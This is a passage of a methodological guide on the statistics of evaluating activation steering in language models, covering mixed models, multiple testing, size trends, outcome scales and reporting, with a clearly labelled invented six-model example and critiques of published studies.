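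*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed and test items and prompt wordings as random, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and don't seek to generalise to a population of models. There is also no list of all language models to sample from, and a company that uses one model cares mainly about that model. Yet Messing's formula for the final uncertainty also includes a term for the choice of models, which makes the intervals wider than necessary for a fixed panel. In simulations with a fixed panel, the intervals contained the true value 99 to 100 percent of the time.

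A gain should be tested on a sample of models because readers will try the method on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, boosts tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, and its original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama. *Steering off Course* also found gains for the 7-billion-parameter model from that generation, of 6 points on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA and 5 on the factual test FACTOR.

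Across all ten models on which Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa, however, the average gain was −0.1 points on TruthfulQA and +0.2 on FACTOR. Treating the ten models as independent gives intervals of roughly −2.3 to +2.1 and −1.3 to +1.7. These averages probably overstate the gain, because Da Silva and colleagues report the best settings found for each model. They call most of the improvements outside the first Llama generation "not significant" without reporting a test, but the averages support that description. The original result held for the model tested but was a poor guide to how DoLa would perform on the others.

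To judge how much the true gains differ in the six-model example, an analyst can compare their spread with the run noise, using a statistic called $Q$:

$$Q=\sum_{m=1}^{6}\frac{(d_m-\bar d)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_m^2}=\frac{34}{10.7}=3.2$$

Each gain has a run-noise standard error of 3.27 points, which is a variance of 10.7. If all six true gains were equal, $Q$ would average 5, its degrees of freedom, and would exceed 3.2 about two-thirds of the time. The measured gains therefore vary no more than we would expect from noise alone. The usual estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the gains minus the noise variance, $6.8-10.7$, which is negative and so is set to zero.

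The true gains may still differ, since the 95% interval for $\tau$ runs from 0 to 5.5 points. If $\tau$ were 3, $Q$ would be significant only about 31 percent of the time, and a new model's gain could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +10 points. A result of "no significant heterogeneity" from six models therefore gives very little information about how consistent the intervention is.

The t-test result in the example also looks significant partly because of luck. The six gains happen to lie closer together than run noise would normally leave them, so their standard error is 1.06 points instead of 1.33. Using the larger standard error with the same t multiplier gives an interval of −0.4 to +6.4 points and a p-value of 0.07.

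### What a mixed model adds

A mixed model, also called a multilevel model, fits all the graded answers at once using fixed and random effects. For steering, the arm is a fixed effect, while the baseline score and the gain can both vary randomly by task. If the models are a sample, both can vary by model too. Letting only the baseline score vary by model would repeat the pseudoreplication error, because the fit would assume that every model has the same true gain. When every model has the same number of runs and tasks, simple averages give the same answer as a mixed model, as Lin notes, so the t-test on six gains works just as well for a claim about the average gain on a fixed set of tasks. Lin suggests using at least 20 models before relying on a mixed model's variance estimates.

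Mixed models are more useful for large, uneven tables of results. *DEPART* (2026) covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It treats the interactions between them as random because estimating hundreds of separate interactions would overfit, whereas a random effect pulls poorly measured estimates towards zero. With $\tau=3$ in the six-model example, the same process would move the largest model's gain from −1 to about +1.2 points, because more than half of the variation in measured gains would be noise.

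Leaving out a random effect can also make an estimate look less precise than it is. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions, treating the models as fixed effects. An initial fit with random effects only for subject categories gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, because the fit then accounted for every model having answered the same questions.

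### Many tests and counts of wins

Testing each model separately makes a false positive more likely. If steering does nothing, six independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For one of the six invented models, with the standard deviation known, this raises the smallest significant gain from 6.4 to 8.6 points. None of the six gains reaches even 6.4 points.

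The Holm procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared all 15 pairs of models, five differences were significant without a correction, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm.

For hundreds of tests, these corrections may leave little power. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) ran 330 tests across 30 application areas and 11 models, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5 percent, rather than the chance of any false positive. Lin recommends specifying a few confirmatory tests in writing beforehand, applying Holm to those, and labelling the rest exploratory. In a steering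 paper, the confirmatory test can be a single test of the average gain, which needs no correction.

Yu and colleagues ran 35 tests on each of three data sets, one for each combination of five methods and seven models, and report no correction for multiple testing. They use a sign-randomisation test to check whether inserted text moves a model towards the right answer more consistently than an undirected disturbance of the same size would. For each question, they take the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, and measure how much the insertion changes this margin. They then give each change a random sign, count how many answers would become right and how many would become wrong, and repeat this 1,000 times. A method passes if the number of answers it corrects is above the 95% random range for corrected answers and the number it breaks is not above the corresponding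 range for broken answers.

Five of the 35 combinations passed on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 12 passed on DRUID, a fact-checking data set. Chance alone should produce at most about 0.9 passes in 35 on average, so if the random ranges are right, chance is unlikely to explain all the passes on either one. One or two of the five MMLU passes could still be due to chance, and the count doesn't show which.

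The random ranges may also be too narrow. Yu and colleagues insert text after each sentence in turn and flip each position's sign independently, although positions in the same question probably tend to change together. Flipping all of a question's positions together, as *FDE-Bench* does with related tasks, would account for that dependence. With wider ranges, some methods that now pass could fail, but others could start to pass because fewer would fail for breaking too many answers.

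A count of passes doesn't reflect the size of the gains. On MedQA, the explanations that raised Gemma 4B's accuracy by 9.3 points failed the test, while blank filler that raised it by 0.9 points passed. The explanations corrected 14.1 percent of answers and broke 4.7 percent, compared with averages of 8.2 and 3.5 percent with random signs. They failed because the share of broken answers was above the random range. Random signs would have raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average, because this model had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to break, but the other 4.6 points are hard to dismiss.

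Counting significant wins is just as misleading with small samples. Demšar found that 4 to 16 percent of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference did this in each year from 1999 to 2003. If steering adds 3 points to all six invented models, each model's test has only 15 percent power, so on average 0.9 of the six tests would be significant. Researchers could then report that steering "works on one model out of six" when it works equally well on all of them.

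The count also depends on the threshold. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors, which summarise a task from worked examples so that a model can perform it without seeing them. After a search over settings, 76 percent of the combinations of model and task recovered at least half of the accuracy achieved with five examples in the prompt, 52 percent recovered at least nine-tenths, and 28 percent recovered all of it. Each test used only 50 word pairs, so even a vector exactly as effective as the five examples would often fall just short of full recovery by chance. The average recovery for each model, with an interval over models or families, would show how well the method works without depending on a cut-off.

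## Judging whether the gain changes with model size

Suppose the invented six-model example had four runs per arm instead of three and gave the same gains. Each gain would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The smallest model's gain of 6 points would be significant (p = 0.03) and the largest model's gain of −1 would not (p = 0.72), but these p-values only compare each gain with zero. Compared with each other, the gains differ by 7 points with a standard error of 4.0 (p = 0.08). Many authors would skip this comparison and conclude from the first two p-values that steering works in small models but not in large ones.

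This mistake is easy to make even when size has no effect. Suppose the true gain from steering is 6 points in each of two models. With three runs per arm, each test has only 45 percent power, so exactly one of the two gains will be significant about half the time.

### The difference between two gains

The right test subtracts one gain from the other and combines their standard errors:

$$D=g_{\text{small}}-g_{\text{large}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_D=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{small}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{large}}^2}$$

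With the example's actual three runs per arm, the gains for the smallest and largest models differ by 7 points, with a standard error of 4.6 and a 95% interval of −2.1 to +16.1. The average gains behind the claim that steering "helps small models most", +5 and +1, differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.13.

These standard errors include only run noise. If the claim covers tasks of a certain kind and both models attempted the same tasks, the analyst can subtract the larger model's gain from the smaller model's on each task, then apply the paired formula for one model to those differences.

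Detecting a difference between two models' gains takes many more runs than detecting a gain of the same size in one model. A 3-point difference takes 224 runs, 56 in each of four arms, compared with 56 in total for a 3-point gain.

### A line through six gains

A regression uses all six models instead of only the two ends. It fits a straight line to the gains, with size measured in doublings, since going from 1 to 2 billion parameters is a much larger change than going from 69 to 70 billion:

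$$g_m=a+b\log_2 N_m+\varepsilon_m$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of parameters in billions, $b$ is the change in gain per doubling of parameter count, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the residual, the distance of a model's gain from the line. For the invented data, $b$ is −0.98 points per doubling, so the line falls from 6.2 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.2 at 70 billion.

Standard software calculates the uncertainty of the slope $b$ from the residuals, which here are −0.2, −0.6, +1.8, −1.5, +1.7 and −1.2 points. Their standard deviation is 1.6 after allowing for the two fitted constants. This gives the slope a standard error of 0.32, with $t=-3.1$ and a p-value of 0.036. An author could report this as a significant decline in the gain with model size.

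But even if the true gains lay exactly on a line, run noise would typically make the measured gains miss it by about 3.3 points, not 1.6. Residuals as small as these would occur in only about 8 percent of repetitions. If the analyst uses the known run noise instead, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{3.27}{\sqrt{\sum_m(\log_2 N_m-\overline{\log_2 N})^2}}=\frac{3.27}{\sqrt{25.1}}=0.65$$

Now $t$ is −1.5, the p-value is 0.13 and the interval is −2.3 to +0.3 points per doubling.

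The software's test is valid. If the true slope is zero, it gives a false positive in 5 percent of experiments, averaged over those with small and large residuals. Among experiments with residuals as small as these, the rate is about 18 percent. An analyst can't recognise such an experiment from the six gains alone, but can if they have measured the run noise.

The standard error of 0.65 is also a minimum, and would rise to 0.89 if the models' true gains varied around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. Data from six models can't rule out variation that large, for the same reason that the heterogeneity test had little power.

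The apparent decline also depends heavily on the largest model. Without that model, the slope is −0.71 and even the software's p-value rises to 0.17. Detecting a true slope of −0.98 with 80 percent power would take 11 runs per arm, or 132 in all, if the models' true gains lay on the line. Splitting the original 36 runs between the smallest and largest models would lower the slope's standard error to 0.44, but results from two models can't show whether the gain falls steadily with size or one of the models is unusual.

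### The same gains on other scales

A rise from 30 to 36 percent and a rise from 82 to 88 percent are both gains of 6 points, but the first removes less than a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes a third. Whether larger models gain less can therefore depend on how the gain is measured. Besides points, it can be measured as the change in log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the score, or as the share of the baseline's errors that steering removes. The log-odds are zero at a score of 50 percent and have no upper or lower limit.

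| Model size (billions) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +0.27 | 9% |
| 3 | +4 | +0.16 | 7% |
| 8 | +5 | +0.20 | 11% |
| 14 | +1 | +0.05 | 3% |
| 32 | +3 | +0.20 | 15% |
| 70 | −1 | −0.09 | −8% |
| Slope per doubling | −0.98 | −0.044 | −1.5 |
| $t$ from the residuals | −3.1 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| $t$ from the run noise | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

*Six-model example (invented data). The last slope is in percentage points.*

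When the gain is measured as the share of errors removed, the 32-billion-parameter model has the largest gain. The slope is negative only because of the 70-billion-parameter model and would be +0.7 without it. This measure is also very imprecise for models that make few errors. Its standard error is about 28 percentage points for the largest model and 4.5 for the smallest, yet an ordinary regression weights them equally. Weighting each model by its precision changes the slope to −0.1, with a standard error of 1.9.

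The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more tasks out of a hundred will succeed. The share of errors removed shows how many of the remaining failures steering would prevent, which is useful when a system is already fairly reliable. Log-odds are useful for comparing how strongly steering pushes each model, because a language model computes its probabilities from scores that behave like log-odds. Strictly, that argument applies to each task separately. A model that always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest may not respond to a moderate push at all, even though its average score leaves room to improve. If tasks vary this much, a logistic mixed model of the individual answers is better than the log-odds of an average.

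The results in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) show the same reversal. The method rescales at most 100 individual activation values instead of adding a whole vector. The version that steers the feed-forward parts of each layer raised accuracy on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 51.8 to 58.0 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 92.1 to 94.1 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Llama gained more in percentage points (6.2 against 2.0), but Gemma gained more in the share of errors removed (25 percent against 13) and in log-odds (0.31 against 0.25). The scores are consistent with a test of 355 problems, which would make Gemma's gain a net seven problems, so the 25 percent is a very rough estimate.

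Percentage increases over the baseline favour weak models even more than point gains do. In *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), steering raised the share of truthful answers from 24 to 58 percent in LLaMA 7B and from 61.8 to 73.3 percent in Llama 2 7B Chat. The abstract reports these gains as improvements of 142 and 19 percent, a more than sevenfold difference. Steering removed 45 and 30 percent of the errors, respectively. An author should choose the main scale before the counted runs and publish the baseline and steered scores, so that readers can calculate the gains on the other scales.

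### Ceilings and floors

Scores near 100 percent have little room to rise, which alone can make the gain decline with model size. If steering shifted the log-odds in all six invented models by 0.27, the amount measured in the smallest, the gains would be 6.0, 6.8, 6.6, 5.4, 4.0 and 2.6 points. A line through these gains has a slope of −0.60 points per doubling, more than half of the observed −0.98.

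The largest model also can't gain more than 12 points, or more than 8 if two of the 50 tasks have wrong answer keys and it answers them correctly. Similar limits apply when the outcome is a trait rather than a skill. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), which steers with prompts instead of activations, found that the small model Phi-3-mini already scored near one end of the range for openness, so it could hardly move further in that direction.

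Floors can have the opposite effect, making the gain seem to grow with size. If a task is so hard that a small model only guesses, the model may have no ability for steering to improve. In Feng and colleagues' tests, unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat scored 50.9 percent on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score 50 percent.

A ceiling isn't a good explanation for every small gain, though. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports that steering raised the probability of the word "she" by only 0.012 and attributes this to a baseline probability of about 0.4. That baseline leaves room for a rise of 0.6. A fixed shift in log-odds also changes a probability most when it is near 0.5, so 0.4 is close to the best place to see an effect. (The paper's table of concepts gives a rise of 0.151 for gender, which suggests that the smaller figure comes from a different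 measurement or is a mistake.)

Adding the baseline score to the regression won't solve the problem in the six-model example, because baseline and log size have a correlation of 0.99, which is too high to separate an effect of size from an effect of having few errors left. Harder tasks would help, as would a separate task set for each model, chosen so that the model scores near 50 percent. The experimenter must choose those sets using baseline runs that don't count towards the gain, because models tend to score higher the next time on tasks picked for low scores, even without steering.

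### Published comparisons that disagree

Four comparisons within model families seem to give four different answers.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built a refusal vector by contrastive activation addition, applied it at each layer in turn, and found weaker effects in larger models. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, also used contrastive activation addition, for about ten behaviours including honesty and several personality traits, and found equal peak effects in a small and a large Llama 3. Billa steered Pythia models towards one of two words, such as "hot" and "cold", and found larger effects in larger models. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used steering to produce examples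 of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, and the smaller of two OLMo 2 models usually did better.

| Models (billions of parameters) | Steering strength | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: 7, 13, 70 | One strength | Probability of the intended answer | Fitted peak effects of 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 |
| Llama 3: 8, 70 | −10 to +10 | Share of answers matching the behaviour | Same peak, at higher strengths in the 70-billion model |
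| Pythia: 0.16, 0.41, 1, 2.8, 6.9 | Unscaled vector | Probability of the target word | Mean rises of 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037 |
| OLMo 2: 7, 32 | 0.1 to 1.0 | Combined success, coherence and diversity | 7-billion model better in 8 of 16 comparisons, 32-billion in 2 |

Some of the disagreement comes from overstating weak evidence. Ali and colleagues fit the curve $y=0.081+2.4e^{-0.42x}$ to three points, where $y$ is the effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. A curve with three constants can pass through three points exactly, so the good fit is no evidence for an exponential law. The fitted effect falls almost entirely between 7 and 13 billion parameters. From 13 to 70 billion, more than two doublings, it drops only from 0.09 to 0.08.

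The roughly 3.4-fold increase that Billa reports for Pythia compares the smallest model with the largest. But the 410-million-parameter model already had the highest average of the five, and a line through the averages rises by 0.003 per doubling of model size, with a p-value of about 0.27. The number of "steerable" concepts rose more steadily, from 5 of 23 to 9, but that count depends on how well the output layer can decode the concept from the model's activations, not on whether steering worked.

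The evidence for equal peaks in Llama 3 is also imprecise. In each model, the peak effect had a standard deviation of about 10 points across behaviours. With roughly ten behaviours, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points if the effects varied independently in the two models. The standard error would be smaller if the same behaviours were easy to steer in both.

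### Units, metrics and tasks

Differences in steering strength could explain why the two Llama results disagree. In Hao and colleagues' sweep, the share of matching answers rose with strength up to +2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to +6 in the 70-billion-parameter one. They describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's. Comparing the models at a single strength would therefore favour the smaller one if that strength were low and the larger one if it were high, even though their best results are the same. Ali and colleagues used only one strength, so the decline they found might come from a difference in units, like the rise that Wu and colleagues first saw in Qwen3. However, Ali and colleagues tested an older generation of Llama on a single behaviour, and only a sweep of those models could show whether this explanation is right.

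Ali and colleagues suggest a different reason for the decline. Larger models do more computation after the steered layer, which might weaken the vector's effect. A ceiling could also contribute. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. They think this is because training had already pushed these chat models towards refusal, leaving less room to steer them further that way. This would explain a decline with size only if the larger models started closer to the ceiling.

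The OLMo comparison may have the same problem with units. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten strengths for both models and appear to have pooled them in each test. If the larger model needs stronger steering, its average over a fixed range will be lower even if its peak is just as high. Their main score is a harmonic mean of success, coherence and the variety of words within each response, so one poor component can outweigh two good ones. Average success alone was also lower in the 32-billion-parameter model, though, so the choice of score doesn't fully explain the gap. The 16 comparisons combine four concepts with four ways of building the vector, always in the same two models. They are fairly good evidence about those models under these settings, and Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo.

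In other cases, whether the gain appears to change with model size depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues steered four LLaMA models whose prompts also included worked examples. The second measure in the table multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Gain in points | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | +11.0 | +15.7 | +13.2 | +14.2 |
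| Truthful × informative | +7.1 | +2.6 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

The slopes are +0.6 and −1.0 points per doubling, and with four models neither is close to significant. The slopes probably differ because "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not as informative. Wang and colleagues report that larger models gave such answers more often in tests of steering without the worked examples.

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, because the 70-billion-parameter model's text stayed coherent at higher strengths. But the same model graded the text, and it may have scored text in its own style more highly. The larger model was less robust on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where steering at a strength of +2 with vectors built from 89 examples lowered its score by 8.4 percent of its baseline and raised the smaller model's by 3.7 percent.

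The choice of task also matters. Feng and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Gemma 2 on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), cause-and-effect questions (COPA) and questions about what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande).

| Gain in points | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | +5.1 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| COPA | +12.0 | +2.2 | +20.2 | +3.8 |
| WinoGrande | +2.4 | +4.9 | +3.6 | +2.7 |

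The smaller model gained more in four of the six comparisons, and COPA was the only task where the direction was the same in both families. Converting the gains to shares of errors removed doesn't change which model gained more in any of the six, so the outcome scale can't explain why the direction differs. Noise might explain the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the two on COPA.

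Units and metrics could explain much of the conflict, but real differences between families and behaviours probably remain. These comparisons each cover at most five sizes, and none gives good reason to expect gains to rise or fall with size in general. It is easier to show that steering works at several sizes than to show how the gain changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched models between English and Chinese in four families and over roughly a tenfold range of sizes, although the best layers differed widely. It tested a 27-billion-parameter model at only some layers, and sensibly treats the result as evidence that the effect persists rather than as a layer-by-layer comparison, since an effect can persist at every size and still shrink.

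### What a size ladder can't separate

Even a precise slope wouldn't show that parameter count causes the change, because the models in a size ladder (a family released in several sizes) usually differ in more than size. Developers may train them on different amounts of data, change the learning rate or the mixture of texts, or train the small ones to imitate a large one. Post-training can also differ, and it can leave one model much closer than the others to the limit of a behaviour such as refusal. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own Qwen3 slope, which describes a series of separately trained models rather than one model made larger.

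Pythia comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. But its larger models don't always have more layers. The five that Billa tested have 12, 24, 16, 32 and 32 layers, from smallest to largest, so the 410-million-parameter model is deeper than the 1-billion one. Their average effects correlate at 0.82 with the number of layers and 0.62 with log size. Five models are too few to show that depth is the cause, but depth fits the dip at 1 billion parameters better than size does.

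Mixing model families makes the problem worse. In a separate test of large models, Wu and colleagues measured effects of +22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, +5.5 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and +4.9 in Qwen3 32B, on their log-probability scale. The models are similar in size, but the largest effect is more than four times the smallest. If the small models in an experiment come mostly from one family and the large ones from another, a difference between families like this one will look like an effect of size.

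Comparing sizes within each family removes the effect of traits that the family's models share. An experimenter with six models could test one small and one large model from each of three families and calculate the difference between their gains in each family, which gives three observations. Even if the smaller model gained more in all three, a sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.25.

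## Writing up the result and checking someone else's

The six-model example began with a careless abstract: "Steering improves performance by 3 points and helps small models most." The table below repeats the scores and adds the other figures, also invented, that a reader needs to judge that sentence.

### The results table

| Model (billions) | Steered layer | Relative strength | Baseline (%) | Steered (%) | Gain (95% interval) | Random directions | General knowledge |
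|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 16 | 0.24 | 30 | 36 | +6 (−0.7 to +12.7) | +1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 12 of 28 | 0.22 | 45 | 49 | +4 (−2.7 to +10.7) | −2 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 14 of 32 | 0.20 | 55 | 60 | +5 (−1.7 to +11.7) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 14 | 18 of 40 | 0.17 | 70 | 71 | +1 (−5.7 to +7.7) | +2 | −0.3 |
| 32 | 28 of 64 | 0.14 | 80 | 83 | +3 (−3.7 to +9.7) | −1 | −0.2 |
| 70 | 36 of 80 | 0.10 | 88 | 87 | −1 (−7.7 to +5.7) | −1 | 0.0 |
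| Average | | | 61.3 | 64.3 | +3.0 (+0.2 to +5.8) | −0.2 | −0.3 |

*Six-model example (invented data). Gains and changes are in percentage points. The baseline and steered arms each have three runs over 50 arithmetic problems. The pooled run-to-run standard deviation is 4.0 points (24 degrees of freedom), and the intervals cover only run-to-run variation on these problems. The experimenter chose the depth and a coefficient of 2 beforehand, using the 8-billion model and 50 other problems. "Random directions" is the average gain from three random vectors of matched length, with one run each. "General knowledge" is the change in accuracy on 1,500 unrelated questions, with an interval of about ±1.1 for each model.*

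Relative strength falls from 0.24 in the smallest model to 0.10 in the largest, so weaker steering could explain why the larger models gained less. The random directions had almost no effect on average, but three single runs per model are too few to measure that effect well. If the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 5 points, as assumed earlier, the steering vector's average lead over them is 3.2 points, with an interval of −0.3 to +6.7. The author therefore can't yet claim that the vector's intended meaning produced the gain.

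*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) has a similar table for six models, with columns for the layer, the baseline, the learned direction and two kinds of control. For Qwen2-7B, the learned direction had an effect of 9.1 points on 617 held-out questions, against −0.8 for a random direction. Each effect is the difference between steering up and steering down, so reading 9.1 points as the gain over the unsteered model could overstate that gain about twofold.

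### What "±" must state

A number after "±" can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. The writer has to state in the caption which of these it is, what varied between the observations, and how many observations there were. For example, "60 ± 4 (standard deviation of three runs with different token-sampling seeds, same steering vector)" is enough.

*H-Scale* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing models rather than steering them, labels its standard deviations unusually well. It gives the number of runs (three) and the divisor (one less than the number of runs), and explains that the standard deviation of the average score was calculated from the three runs' averages, not by combining the standard deviations of the separate benchmarks. The divisor matters because some software divides by the number of runs by default, which shrinks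 a three-run standard deviation by 18 percent.

### Rewriting the abstract

The data support this version of the claim:

> On 50 arithmetic problems, steering raised the average score of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by 3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.8). The interval is based on three runs per arm and reflects only run-to-run variation. We could not determine whether the gain depends on model size or exceeds the effect of steering in random directions.

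The revised claim replaces "performance" with "50 arithmetic problems" because the experiment measured nothing else and the interval doesn't account for a different choice of problems. It is limited to the six named models because the sign-flip test, which addresses models in general, gave a p-value of 0.094. The gain is described as an average because no single model's gain is distinguishable from zero. The claim about small models was removed because the difference between the three smaller and three larger models had a p-value of 0.13, and the models were steered at different relative strengths.

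The *evalci* library produces one-line claims that contain the difference, its interval, the name of the test, the p-value and the sample size. Chandrahas gives an example that ends "n = 1,319". In a steering paper, the claim also needs to specify what n counts, since "n = 36" could mean 36 runs or 36 tasks.

Other results need other sentences. If the 8-billion model had 28 runs per arm and the same gain, the author could write:

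> Steering raised the 8-billion model's score on these 50 problems by 5 points (95% interval 2.9 to 7.1, 28 runs per arm).

The largest model's result is unresolved, and "steering had no effect" would be wrong:

> The 70-billion-parameter model scored 1 point lower with steering (95% interval −7.7 to +5.7), so we cannot tell whether steering helps or harms it.

Zolfaghari describes a similar outcome well, writing that the results "do not provide reliable evidence for or against a causal role" for the steered direction.

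A gain in only some models requires an interval for the difference between the groups. Suppose three models came from family A and three from family B:

> The average gain was 9 points in the family A models and 1 point in the family B models, a difference of 8 points (95% interval 2.5 to 13.5).

If the author noticed the grouping only after seeing the gains, the sentence should also call the comparison exploratory.

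### What to disclose

Some information doesn't fit in a results table but can change how a reader interprets it:

- Every layer and strength tried, the data used to compare them, and the rule that picked the winner. IJCAI, a general AI conference, asks for the number and range of values tried and the selection criterion.
- Every failed or excluded run in each arm, and the rule for excluding it.
- Which random choice each seed fixed. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* lists the seeds of its five random control directions and gives the spread of its results across them. In one condition, the average effect was 4.94, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a range of 4.84 to 5.06.
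- The main test, and whether the author chose it before or after seeing the counted runs.
- Every model tested, including those that showed no gain and those dropped after a pilot.

Unreadable answers need particular attention in steering experiments because strong steering can garble an answer until the grader can't read it. Suppose the baseline solves 15 of 50 problems, while the steered model solves 16 and gives 4 unreadable answers. Counting those 4 as wrong gives a gain of 2 percentage points. Dropping them raises the steered score to 16 out of 46 and the gain to 4.8 points.

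Authors may not know which rule their software applies to failed or skipped attempts. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and agents, and none showed the number of such attempts beside the headline score. Of the 51 entries classified (one repository counted twice), 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 absorbed them into the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere.

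Stating the test in advance is most useful when a result narrowly fails it. Jung and colleagues report all 2,400 planned outputs (100 matched seeds, four conditions and six strengths). At one low strength, the 95% intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero, but both p-values were 0.0549 after the Holm correction. They report that these effects did not meet the study's criterion. An author who had not stated a criterion could have presented the same two intervals as a success.

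### Why to release scores for each run and task

In the six-model example, a file with every graded answer in the main comparison would have only 1,800 rows, one for each combination of model, arm, run and task. Readers could use it to run a paired test, group related tasks or check whether one strange run produced the gain.

Without such a file, they have to use weaker methods. Chandrahas re-analysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Only the averages were public, so the analysis had to treat the models' answers as unrelated samples. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. A paired test might well have separated some of those neighbours, but it requires knowing which questions each model got right.

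Scores from individual runs can also settle contradictions within a paper. In one table in *H-Scale*, the method raises the average score of a model compressed with a technique called 4over6 from 79.99 to 80.49. In another table, for what appears to be the same comparison, the scores are 80.32 and 80.35. On two of the five benchmarks, the scores with and without the method are swapped between the tables. With the published standard deviations and three runs each, a gain of 0.50 points would have a p-value of about 0.03, while a gain of 0.03 points would be indistinguishable from zero. Readers can't tell from the published averages which table is right.

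Releasing the generated text as well lets others regrade it. Masters and colleagues changed only the scoring rule on saved outputs, and reported scores moved by as much as 20.9 points. A steering gain is usually less sensitive to the scoring rule because the same rule is applied to the steered and unsteered answers, unless steering changes their length or format.

Authors who can't release task scores can still print more than two averages. Miller recommends a table with the paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. A reader can then check the paired standard error:

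$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. In Miller's own fictional example for HumanEval, standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64 give 2.6 points, but the table has 2.1. The difference isn't significant either way, but the slip is visible only because Miller printed all four numbers.

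### Two steering papers from 2026

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using 67 behaviours and three models. They report each model's steered layer and total number of layers. They generated four samples at each of five strengths for up to 96 prompts. Steering with random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. The smallest effect the design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12, and the median significant effect was about twice that. They compare effect sizes only within a model because the usable range of strengths differs between models.

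These figures also show the limits of the results. Ong and colleagues set non-significant effects to zero, but with this detection limit, an effect of nearly 0.1 could be reported as zero. The t-test treats all the prompts as independent, though they come from six sets of 16. A claim about other kinds of request would rest on only six kinds.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports its results less completely. It gives 95% intervals from resampling the test questions in an appendix and says they are too wide for firm claims of significance under greedy decoding, but then stresses that the method "consistently improves" on the baseline across all four data sets and both models. The intervals are about ±6 points on the two smaller sets, of 229 and 254 questions, which is the width expected for one method's accuracy. Because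 both methods answered the same questions, the comparison needs an interval for the paired difference instead.

That interval could be much narrower, depending on how many wrong answers steering corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. Reporting those two counts for each data set would have let readers do the paired test without new runs.

### Testing a claim from summary figures

Suppose a paper reports 62 ± 4 percent with steering and 57 ± 4 without, from five runs each. If "±" means standard deviation, the standard error of the gain is

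$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{5}+\frac{4^2}{5}}=2.5\text{ points}$$

and $t=5/2.5$, or about 2.0. With 8 degrees of freedom, significance at the 5 percent level requires 2.31, so the gain falls short. Its interval is −0.8 to +10.8 points.

| Meaning of "± 4" | Implied run-to-run standard deviation | Standard error of the gain | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
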